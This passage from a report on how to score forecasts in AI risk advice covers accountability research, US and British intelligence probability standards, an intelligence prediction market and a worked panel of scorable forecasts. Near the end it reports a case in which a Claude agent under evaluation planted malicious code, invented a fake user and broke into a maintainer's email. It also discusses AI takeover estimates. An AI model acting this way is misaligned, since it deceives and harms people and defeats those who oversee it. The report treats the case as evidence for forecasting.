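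The project kept score throughout, so its tests don't show that scoring is unnecessary. They measured how much training and teamwork help people who already have scores, and the results might have been different for people without them. Tracking depends on scores, since nobody can identify the top 2% without a record. The tracking test is also the hardest of the three to interpret, because the elite forecasters differed from everyone else before they joined their teams. Still, if luck had put them at the top, they should have done worse the following year, but they improved.

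### When accountability makes judgment worse

Before the tournament, most psychologists would have expected process accountability to work better than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory experiments in which people who had to explain their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects. The usual explanation is that being judged on results puts people under stress without showing them how to do better.

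Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to real organisations. In the laboratory, people who had to justify their method usually didn't know which methods their judges considered good, so they had to consider the problem from several sides. An analyst in an agency generally knows which methods her superiors approve of, and can satisfy them by using those methods without much thought. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect, since those groups often got an interview about their thinking while the outcome groups got a bonus or a grade.

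Laboratory results also depend on the task. In three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) found that process accountability worked better than outcome accountability on simple problems, where people only had to add up the clues, but not on complex ones. In two later experiments, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found that having to justify a judgment made people less confident and no more accurate.

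*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when having to answer to somebody reduces people's biases, when it has no effect, and when it makes them worse. A later review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019), covers 266 experiments. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said people think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, if they respect the audience but don't know its views, and if they have no earlier statement to defend. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

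*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people gave their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. People who knew the listener's politics shifted their answers towards the listener's views. Those who didn't know thought about the issues in a more complex and self-critical way. But people who had to commit to a position before writing down their thoughts mostly used those thoughts to defend it.

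No later event could prove these opinions wrong, so people lost nothing by shifting them. Professionals may shift too, even when accuracy is part of the job. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting with real advertising agency staff and found that accountability could lead managers to give more emphasis to information their key constituencies would accept than to the most accurate information.

People who regard the audience as illegitimate may insist on their views more loudly or stop making an effort, according to a passage Beck quotes from the 1999 review. A company evaluator who thinks the scorers want to embarrass her employer could do either.

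Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that outcome accountability can push analysts towards the consensus, on the theory that nobody can fire all of them, and can tempt them to hoard information from colleagues. They also describe managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers kept earnings rising by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Managers of analysts could similarly raise scores by adding easy questions. But Tetlock and Mellers also point out that a record of accuracy can protect an analyst who was right when her superiors were wrong, while a review of her methods by those superiors may not.

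The most direct evidence against scoring comes from Welton Chang, the tournament study's lead author. His doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports a series of studies in which accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes worsened it. He gives world politics as an example of a highly random environment and national security decisions as an example of a politically charged one.

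That is hard to reconcile with the tournament, which was about world politics. The most likely explanation is that the outcomes it asked about were only moderately random. Chang and colleagues suggest that their results apply best to forecasts one to two years ahead, where skill still matters somewhat. They also acknowledge that ten months of clear questions with quick answers may have made learning unusually easy. When results are mostly luck, people who are scored learn to repeat whatever happened to work last time.

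### Which of these AI risk advice resembles

Some AI risk advice closely resembles the tournament. An evaluator who makes several 30-day forecasts a month about whether a safeguard will hold could learn from the scores as the volunteers did. The outcome group received about 30 rounds of scores in ten months, so an adviser who makes six such forecasts a year would need five years to get as much feedback. An estimate of the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is much more like the hard cases in Chang's dissertation, and a good score in a year without an epidemic would teach the adviser almost nothing.

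The social conditions are less encouraging. An evaluator on contract to a developer knows that the developer wants to release its model, and an adviser to a White House that has just restricted a model can guess which answer is welcome. In the 1989 experiment, that kind of knowledge led people to conform. Experts who have already argued in public about AI's dangers also have a position to defend, the condition that made people most rigid.

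Scoring accuracy should help with the first problem. An adviser who has to justify her forecast to a minister can satisfy him by agreeing with him. If she is also scored on what happens, she can expect a worse score whenever she shifts her forecast to please him, provided the question resolves while the score still matters to her. The second problem is harder to fix, but the tournament's rules suggest a partial remedy. Volunteers could change a forecast on any day before the question closed, so admitting an early mistake improved their scores. An adviser who gets only one chance to state a probability has more reason to keep defending it after it starts to look wrong.

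### Private scores and public scores

None of these experiments tests whether scores should be public. Chang and colleagues varied what forecasters were accountable for, not who saw their scores. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned forecasters to private or public scores. The benefits of scoring in the tournament are therefore not evidence for making scores public.

The psychology could support arguments for or against publishing scores. Publication makes a bad forecast more damaging to the adviser, so it might strengthen whatever made the outcome group improve. It also adds an audience of journalists, rival companies and campaigners, many of whose views the adviser already knows. She might then stay close to the consensus, since a public mistake is less damaging when everyone else made it too. Private scores could avoid that problem but be easier to ignore. Research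 on how publicity affects committees is only indirectly relevant, because it mostly covers what people say in meetings, not how accurate their forecasts are.

The organisers of a tournament like IARPA's could run the missing experiment quite cheaply by giving everyone the same questions, scoring them the same way, and randomly choosing whose scores to publish by name. Besides accuracy, they would need to record which questions people declined to answer and how often they moved their forecasts towards 50%, because an adviser who fears a public miss can protect her average by avoiding hard questions, which are often the ones her client most needs answered.

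## How intelligence agencies hold confidential forecasts to a standard

For more than seventy years, intelligence agencies have given governments secret forecasts about serious dangers, with outside overseers checking their work. This makes them the closest existing model for scoring AI risk advice. They have tried fixed vocabularies, percentages, written standards and an internal prediction market. Most of that effort has gone into how analysts word forecasts, and very little into finding out whether the forecasts came true.

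### Kent's table and the weatherman

In March 1951, an American National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers responsible for the estimates, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. That startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

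Kent told this story in a 1964 article, "Words of Estimative Probability", and proposed tying the words to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take 10. Kent called the people who resisted such schemes "poets" and those who wanted them "mathematicians". According to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the American debate, the poets mostly prevailed over the next decade, and words without numbers remained the norm.

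In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, began a trial in which analysts put a percentage on judgments in selected reports and added a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had kept complaining about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, two generals who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, agreed that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

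At the end of the trial, the agency surveyed 750 readers of one of its report series, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they said gave them more confidence in the agency's judgment, and few saw any use for the letters. Because so few readers replied, the favourable majority may have been mostly enthusiasts. Still, the agency dropped the letters in July 1976 and extended the percentages to every major judgment in that series. It kept using the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

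Marchio has not found a document that explains why it stopped. He thinks the main reason was that its backers left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, doubted that putting numbers on uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". Most customers didn't push to keep the numbers. When a CIA research centre interviewed 97 users and producers of intelligence in 1977, none mentioned the experiments with numbers as something to copy. Some analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement.

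Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote reports during the trial, gave a reason that is more relevant to a scoring scheme. He said the percentages didn't always work well, partly because analysts had too little training and partly because the agency didn't consistently track the accuracy of their judgments. The agency had adopted percentages like those in weather forecasts without the daily checks that make weather forecasters' percentages good. Readers couldn't know whether one analyst's 70% deserved more trust than another's "probably", so it is understandable that they didn't miss the percentages.

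### After Iraq

The next big push came from two failures, the September 11 attacks and an October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate attached levels of confidence to its judgments without defining them, and nobody found the weapons after the invasion. In response, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which requires reviewers to examine whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". In 2007, ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, turned this requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

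The first version left a lot unspecified. An internal study released by ODNI (2024), with information up to April 2019, shows that agencies disagreed for years about what the required confidence levels meant. In 2007 and 2008, officials drafted standards for expressing uncertainty, but ODNI never approved them. In 2011, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, told ODNI that analysts should give numerical probabilities whenever possible, reasoning that without numbers they could neither communicate clearly nor check their accuracy over time.

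The version now in force, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of "tradecraft", the agencies' word for professional method. Analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments;
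4. analyse alternative explanations and outcomes;
5. show why the subject matters to the reader;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how their judgments differ from earlier reports, or that they don't;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

A scheme for AI risk advice could adopt several of these almost unchanged. The seventh is especially useful because without it a client may never notice that the advice has reversed. An evaluator who told a developer in March that a model was unlikely to help a cyberattacker, and in June that it was likely to, would have to say whether the model, the evidence or her reasoning had changed.

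### Seven steps, and a rule about confidence

The second standard contains the probability scale. Analysts who express likelihood in words must choose from two sets of seven terms, with each term tied to a range of percentages. British agencies have a similar scale, the "probability yardstick", from the Cabinet Office's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
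|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
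| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance has to round down to "highly unlikely" or up to "unlikely". The American scale has a term for every probability between 1% and 99%. The scales also differ in the middle, where the British "realistic possibility" stops short of 50%. A reader without the yardstick could easily take that phrase to mean anything from 5% to 60%, much as the State Department misread "serious possibility" in 1951.

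In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the yardstick to judge that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The probability and the deadline are clear, and the two years have passed. But attacks rise for many reasons, so checking the forecast would require an agreed way to measure how much of any increase was due to AI.

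Tying words to probability ranges helps readers more than it helps scorers. Suppose an American analyst calls an event "unlikely" and it happens. If she meant 20%, her Brier score is 0.64, and if she meant 45%, it is 0.30. A scorer could use the midpoint of the range, 32.5%, which gives 0.46, but she never chose that number. The scale is also too coarse for the dangers that worry AI risk advisers most. Both of Righetti's figures for the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic, 0.15% and 1.0%, are at or below the bottom of the American scale, so an analyst using its words would call the risk "remote" before and after a nearly sevenfold increase.

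The directive separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence behind the judgment. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Robert Cardillo, a senior ODNI official, had issued a similar rule for the president's daily briefing in 2013, after senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what analysts meant. Under such a rule, a forecast about AI might read, "An outside team will very likely break this safeguard within 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgment, because testers saw only an early version."

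That is clearer than "we have low confidence that the safeguard will hold", which could mean that the safeguard is weak or that the evidence is. But the rule did not end the confusion. The study that ODNI released found that the same factors, such as the quality of the sources, affect both likelihood and confidence. It gives a nonsensical example in which analysts judge an invasion "almost certain" but have "low confidence" in that judgment. It also noted that most reports seem to use "moderate" confidence by default.

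The agencies were still revising their guidance in December 2018, and it had still not shown that confidence levels are a reliable guide to uncertainty. A record of outcomes could help settle that. If "high confidence" judgments have much better Brier scores than "low confidence" ones, the labels carry information, and if not, analysts could stop arguing about them.

### Who checks the analysts

The head of each agency must ensure that analysts receive annual training in the directive's standards, a requirement ODNI added in 2023. Each agency must also review its own reports against the standards and send ODNI a yearly account. ODNI also reviews reports from all the agencies, choosing particular regions or subjects each year. It says it evaluates hundreds of finished reports and interviews senior customers. The findings go to Congress and the agencies, and good reports become training material.

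Analysts who think someone has distorted a judgment can go to an ombuds, an official who hears complaints in confidence. The ODNI Analytic Ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes or open an inquiry. The directive bars the ombuds from holding any other post in the office, to protect their neutrality. Analysts from other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe these won't protect their identity.

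The intelligence agencies' system is more developed than any that covers private AI risk advice. It lets overseers see secret work without publishing it, and gives junior analysts somewhere to take complaints about their superiors. An evaluator whose client presses her to soften a finding might well want a similar place to complain.

### The record nobody has to keep

The reviewers grade reports against the standards, which mostly concern how an analyst reached a judgment and explained it, so they can grade a report the day it appears. A report that gives a clear probability, good sources and serious alternatives can earn the same marks whether or not the event later happens. The directive doesn't require anyone to check which forecasts came true or to keep a running record of the results.

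The eighth standard comes close to requiring scored forecasts. Analysts should make the most accurate judgments possible and should not avoid hard ones "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". They should state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect, because "clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available". ODNI therefore asks analysts to write forecasts that could be scored, but it does not assign anyone to score them.

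There are decent reasons to judge the method instead of the results, since outcomes may take years or never become public, and a careful analyst can be unlucky. But in the IARPA tournament, forecasters judged on method were less accurate than those judged on results. A reviewer who never sees the outcomes also can't learn which of the nine standards go with better forecasts, though possibly all of them do.

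The Canadian division whose analysts forecast so well also took the missing step of tracking outcomes. Its director did this as quality control within an ordinary office, so an agency can keep score without a tournament or a new law. But the arrangement depended on one manager's interest, just as the American percentages of 1976 had depended on Ellsworth and Wilson.

The scale can't serve even its limited purpose if analysts ignore it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments says only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. By this account, analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting the table, and much of their best work consists of emails and phone calls, where nobody thinks about a seven-step scale. This is one person's impression, though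 the former analyst has little reason to invent it. Some analysts may use the words in roughly the official sense without looking them up.

The former analyst proposes four broader categories, arguing that analysts would use them more often and that demanding exactness makes judgments less accurate. The first claim is plausible, but the second conflicts with a test that Friedman, who surveyed the NATO officials, published with several colleagues in 2018. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournament into categories like those that intelligence analysts use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Rounding to four categories would probably lose more accuracy than rounding to seven. For AI risk advice, which clients also often get by phone, it would be better to ask the adviser for one number and write it down.

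### New reviewers, old standards

The directive's text does not seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026, and it remains on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. Different people now apply it, and they have used its language to attack earlier work.

In June 2025, the CIA reviewed the 2016 assessment of Russian interference in the American election. CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) criticises the rushed process, which gave the main authors less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree it formally with other agencies. This criticism would be fair even if every judgment in the assessment were correct.

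The Strategic Futures Group, the long-range forecasting arm of the National Intelligence Council, published *Global Trends* every four years. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had her team examine the 2025 draft, and her office said the draft violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* cites former officials who said instead that the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The dispute ended one of the government's few regular long-range forecasts.

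In February 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds published over a decade, and an internal CIA review agreed that they fell short of the standards and were not politically independent, according to CIA (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, replied that such judgments must be left to intelligence professionals (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). In *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, Joey Stabile argues that one retracted report, on women in white supremacist violence, contained strong analysis.

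The CIA gave no sign of having checked whether anything in the 19 reports had come true, though it could have checked at least one of the three it published. According to that report's title, pandemic shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development. It dates from July 2020, so six years later somebody could look up how large the shortages were and what followed. The answer would not settle the director's complaint that the subject reflected an analyst's politics. But it would give both sides a fact to argue about, whereas any director has wide latitude in interpreting "impartial" and "rigorous".

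The agencies' internal safeguards have also been under strain this past year. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes Shane Harris of The Atlantic, who reported on the CIA ombudsman's yearly survey. He found that since Donald Trump returned to office, significantly more employees worry that political influence undermines objective analysis. Harris relied on anonymous accounts of unpublished results, and nobody outside the agency knows how many employees answered the voluntary survey. A confidential ombudsman can evidently detect a problem like this but can't do much about it.

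ODNI, which runs the reviews of reports, has also lost staff. In June, its acting director removed about 50 people (DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). By November, a new director, Jay Clayton, was struggling to find analysts for the National Intelligence Council because the CIA was reluctant to lend its staff, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026). Whether the reviews have continued on the same scale is not public.

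### A prediction market for secrets

For ten years, the American agencies had a system that scored forecasts. In 2010, ODNI launched an experimental prediction market on a classified network. Thousands of intelligence staff could join, and several hundred took part regularly. They used points, not money, to buy and sell shares in the answers to questions such as whether two armed groups would clash before a given date. If a share that pays 100 points when the event happens sells for 30, the market's forecast is 30%. As a by-product, the market produced a dated probability, a rule for deciding the outcome, and feedback for everyone who had made a forecast, none of which the directive requires.

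In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 classified reports from October 2012 to May 2014. Experts from several agencies had agreed on the judgments in these high-quality reports. The researchers posted 99 forecasts from the reports as questions on the market. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so the researchers recruited five experienced analysts who had not written them. For each question, one to four of these analysts read the relevant report and estimated the probability its wording implied.

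Neither the market nor the reports did well. The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the probabilities readers took from the reports were off by 42. Of the events readers took the reports to call 60% to 80% likely, a third happened, compared with 27% of those the market put in that range. But the market put far fewer events there and more near the bottom of the scale, where they usually belonged.

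Newer information doesn't seem to explain the market's lead. The questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so traders had information that the reports could not have included. But the lead was smallest for the questions with the longest delay. When readers considered later events in interpreting the reports, their error fell only from 42 points to 39.

Two smaller results are more useful for designing a scheme to score AI advice. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers judged, their readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more. The readers were professionals and the reports were some of the agencies' best work, yet one reader could have thought an event improbable while another thought it nearly certain. Also, in 37 instances, a reader changed her own forecast in the opposite direction to the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes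 made it more accurate. A report's reasoning can evidently help a reader even when its forecast is poor, so a scheme that scored only forecasts would miss part of what the client is paying for.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the study had not really measured the reports. Readers gave their own forecast on each question just before estimating what the report implied, and Mandel doubted that people can set aside a number they have just produced. The two sets of estimates were strongly correlated (0.52). He also recalculated the results as Brier scores.

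| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five analysts working alone matched the market. After reading the reports, they slightly beat it, though possibly by chance. The reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. The best reader's estimates scored 0.145 and the worst's 0.362.

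Some of the correlation that Mandel found is unavoidable, because a reader's personal forecast and their interpretation of a report concern the same event. A fairer test compares one reader's personal forecasts with a different reader's interpretations, since neither could have influenced the other. That correlation is 0.26, against 0.43 when both come from the same reader. So personal opinion probably did affect the interpretations, and accounts for about 12% of the variation in them. That is too little to support the claim that the study merely compared the market with five outsiders.

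Mandel's other criticisms are harder to answer. Market participants choose their questions and when to forecast, while an analyst writes about what her manager assigns, when the minister needs it. People who join a forecasting market may also already be better forecasters, and they get clear feedback. Any of these differences, rather than the wisdom of crowds, might explain the market's lead. Mandel proposes a better trial in which some analysts work in their usual way while the market answers the same questions. Some of those analysts would use the directive's seven terms, and others would use numbers from the start.

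The dispute is a reason to state forecasts as numbers. Both sides agree on what the market forecast because its prices are on record. They disagree about what the reports forecast, and statistics cannot recover a probability that their authors never stated.

### Did outsiders really beat the analysts by 30%?

The most famous claim about the market came from the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, who wrote on 1 November 2013 that top forecasters in the IARPA tournament "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" with access to secret data. People have repeated this ever since as proof that amateurs using the internet forecast better than professionals with secret intelligence.

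The evidence is weaker than that. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning tournament team, explain that the best-known comparison is a later study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager. It covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014 and found the team's method 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence agencies' market. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his figure, so it must have rested mostly on other evidence, which nobody has identified.

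Goldstein's study also compared group forecasts rather than individuals. It compared a formula that combined the forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, the project's elite group, with the price on the agencies' market. Good Judgment acknowledges that it has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any particular analyst. The company sells forecasts, so its willingness to narrow a flattering claim counts in its favour.

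The 34.7% figure still suggests that a well-run public tournament can out-forecast a classified market on the same questions. The result may reflect how the forecasts were combined more than who made them, and it is not evidence about the written reports that officials receive. For AI risk advice, it is a reason to have outsiders answer some of the advisers' questions as a check, provided that the questions can be shared with them.

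### What became of the markets

The American market closed in 2020. Friedman and two colleagues later interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies had never made it a regular part of their reporting. The interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the market could do. Much the same had happened in the 1970s, when most readers of intelligence were satisfied with words like "probably".

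Secrecy may have helped the market last for a decade. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency announced the Policy Analysis Market, a public scheme for betting on events in the Middle East, and it was cancelled a day later amid an outcry. The classified market drew little public attention, but it also had few outside defenders when it ended.

Britain's Cabinet Office launched its own internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, as the American one closed. Within a year, about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied governments had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. The government does not appear to have published how accurate they were.

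## Writing advice that can be scored, and sealing it

A scheme for AI risk advice needs the clear writing that the American directive requires, and a record that neither the adviser nor the client can edit afterwards.

An invented panel makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose five advisers brief the technology minister of a medium-sized country:

- Okafor tests models at the government's AI institute and writes technical reports.
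- Lindqvist runs an evaluation firm whose main customers are AI developers.
- Rao is an intelligence analyst who covers cybercrime.
- Moreau, a biologist, advises on engineered diseases.
- Haddad used to be an executive at an AI company. The minister phones him when something is in the news.

In January 2027 the minister must decide whether to pay for backup computer systems in public hospitals and whether to propose a law requiring developers to submit new models for government tests before release.

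### From a memo to a forecast

Rao sends her this paragraph: "Criminal groups are turning to AI. Attacks on hospitals are likely to become more serious, and existing defences may prove inadequate. The government should act promptly."

The first step is to pick the claims the decision depends on. One test is whether the minister would choose differently if the claim were false. "Criminal groups are turning to AI" fails that test for the decision on hospital money, because a hospital needs backups whether or not its attacker used a chatbot. She needs to know how likely an attack is to disable a hospital. Leaving AI out of the forecast also makes it much easier to settle, since investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used. For the testing law, AI's role is the main point, and Rao would have to write a separate forecast about it. His last sentence is a recommendation, so it stays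 in the memo unscored.

Each claim that passes the test then needs an event, a deadline, a probability and a named source that will settle it. Rao's claim becomes: "There is a 65% chance that, between 1 February 2027 and 31 January 2028, at least one public hospital will have to cancel planned operations on three days in a row because of an attack on its computers. The health ministry's monthly incident list will settle this."

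| Adviser | Words to the minister | Forecast | Probability | Settled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | "The new model's safeguards look fragile." | Within 30 days of its release, an outside team will publish a universal jailbreak of the model | 70% | Two university laboratories that repeat the method |
| Lindqvist | "We found no major concerns at this stage." | Within 90 days of release, the developer will withdraw or restrict the model for safety reasons | 5% | The developer's public notices |
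| Rao | "Attacks on hospitals are likely to become more serious." | As above | 65% | The health ministry's incident list |
| Moreau | "We cannot exclude misuse by a lone actor." | During 2027, prosecutors will charge someone in the country with using an AI model to try to make a biological weapon | 1% | Court records |
| Haddad | "They'll have AI doing half the research by summer." | By 30 June 2027, one of three named developers will report that its agents finish at least half of its day-long research tasks unaided | 40% | The developers' published reports |

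Okafor's own institute could easily repeat the jailbreak, but it shouldn't judge whether a forecast by one of its staff came true. Lindqvist's entry shows that "no major concerns" committed her to little, because the phrase is compatible with a 5% chance of a withdrawal and, for some readers, with 25%. Somebody else can describe the event for her, but she has to choose the probability herself.

Advisers will rightly object that the forecasts are narrower than what they meant. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) report the same complaint from professional forecasters in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. One example is a prediction that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. The phrase conveys something important, that a government will accept a result it didn't want, and any precisely defined event leaves out part of that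 meaning. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that most of its staff's forecasts about grants were imprecise, because stating the most important things precisely would have been impossible or far too expensive.

The adviser should send the minister the memo unchanged, along with the forecasts as a sample of what the adviser expects. If the adviser can't think of any checkable event that her warning makes more likely, the warning may still be true, but the minister is taking it on trust.

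### A "high risk" within three years

On 9 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He is the sort of person governments consult. He used to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself in the lecture (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

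In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano defining a takeover as AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, so that a person trying to stop them would have about as much success as one trying to stop the US military. Asked, in effect, what "high" meant, Christiano called it hard to say, but put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead.

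So the remark has a deadline, 9 November 2029, a rough event, and numbers that a listener can compare. A steady yearly risk of about 21% adds up to about 50% over three years, because the chance of avoiding the event in all three years is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 50%. Christiano said that much of the risk lay beyond the first year, so a first-year figure between 10% and 21% at full speed would fit everything he said.

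He gave no probability for the case in which governments slow development down, saying only that the risk would remain "exceptionally high". That number would be the most useful one for a minister, because the difference between it and the coin-flip estimate is how much she would reduce the risk by acting. He also didn't say how anyone would tell whether development had gone "as fast as possible".

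The remark also lacks a source that could settle whether it was right. Christiano's definition requires somebody to try to stop the AI systems and fail. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as expecting that during such an attempt it would be "very unclear what is happening", with people unable to tell a problem caused by AI from one caused by a government or a company abusing it. A scoring body would be just as confused, and it probably wouldn't be operating after a successful takeover.

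Nearer events can be scored in place of the distant one, and the evidence that worries Christiano is the obvious place to look for them. In his lectures he described an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, that put malicious code on the software site GitHub during an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that when the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent invented another user to vouch for the code and broke into a maintainer's email. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

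| Christiano's evidence or claim | A forecast that could stand in | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that deceived the maintainers | By 9 November 2027, the AI Security Institute will publish at least three more cases in which an agent deceives someone outside the test without instructions to do so | The institute's reports |
| Intruders at two developers | By 9 November 2027, OpenAI or Anthropic will confirm that outsiders copied the weights of an unreleased model | Company statements, court papers and securities filings |
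| Superintelligence within a year | By 16 November 2027, METR will report that a model completes half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person three months | METR's published results |

None of these is very good. The institute could publish more cases just because it ran more tests, so the share of test runs that produced a case would be better than a count. The forecast about intruders depends on the companies' candour as well as their security. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a model could do them very well without being able to overthrow anyone.

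We may also learn little from stand-ins about the question people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had forecasters who feared an AI catastrophe work with sceptics to find near-term questions that would bring their views together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that answering one of the best short-term questions would be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about 1 point.

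Officials can learn more from a stand-in by asking the adviser in advance how much it would change his mind. Suppose Haddad puts a takeover at 50% and gives the first stand-in in the table a 40% chance. If he says three more deceptions would raise his takeover estimate to 60%, then their absence must lower it to about 43%, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to his current one (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 43% ≈ 50%). If he says that deceptions would alarm him but their absence wouldn't reassure him, his estimates are inconsistent, and the minister can find that out the same afternoon. In November 2027 she can also check whether he changed his estimate as he said he would.

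### If the law passes, then

Ministers mostly want to know what will happen if they act and what will happen if they don't. An adviser can answer with a pair of conditional forecasts. Okafor might say that if the testing law is in force by 1 July 2027, there's a 15% chance that some developer will have to withdraw a model for safety reasons in the following year, and that if it isn't, the chance is 30%. On 1 July, the scoring body voids the forecast whose condition failed. It scores the other in the normal way.

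The condition needs to be defined as carefully as the event. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* tries to do this in its draft forecasting questions about American law. One question is whether, by the end of 2028, the law will require outside tests before a company can release some AI systems. Another is whether, if so, it will also require tests for intentional deception. The post defines an outside tester as one whose key staff hold no shares in the developer and have no close ties to its managers, including friendships of more than a year. This definition is precise, but a scorer would struggle to check the friendships.

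Another question in the post depends on a company having built a model that would reach a dangerous threshold "if tested". Without the test, nobody can tell whether that condition was met, so an adviser should write "if the developer reports" or "if the institute finds" instead.

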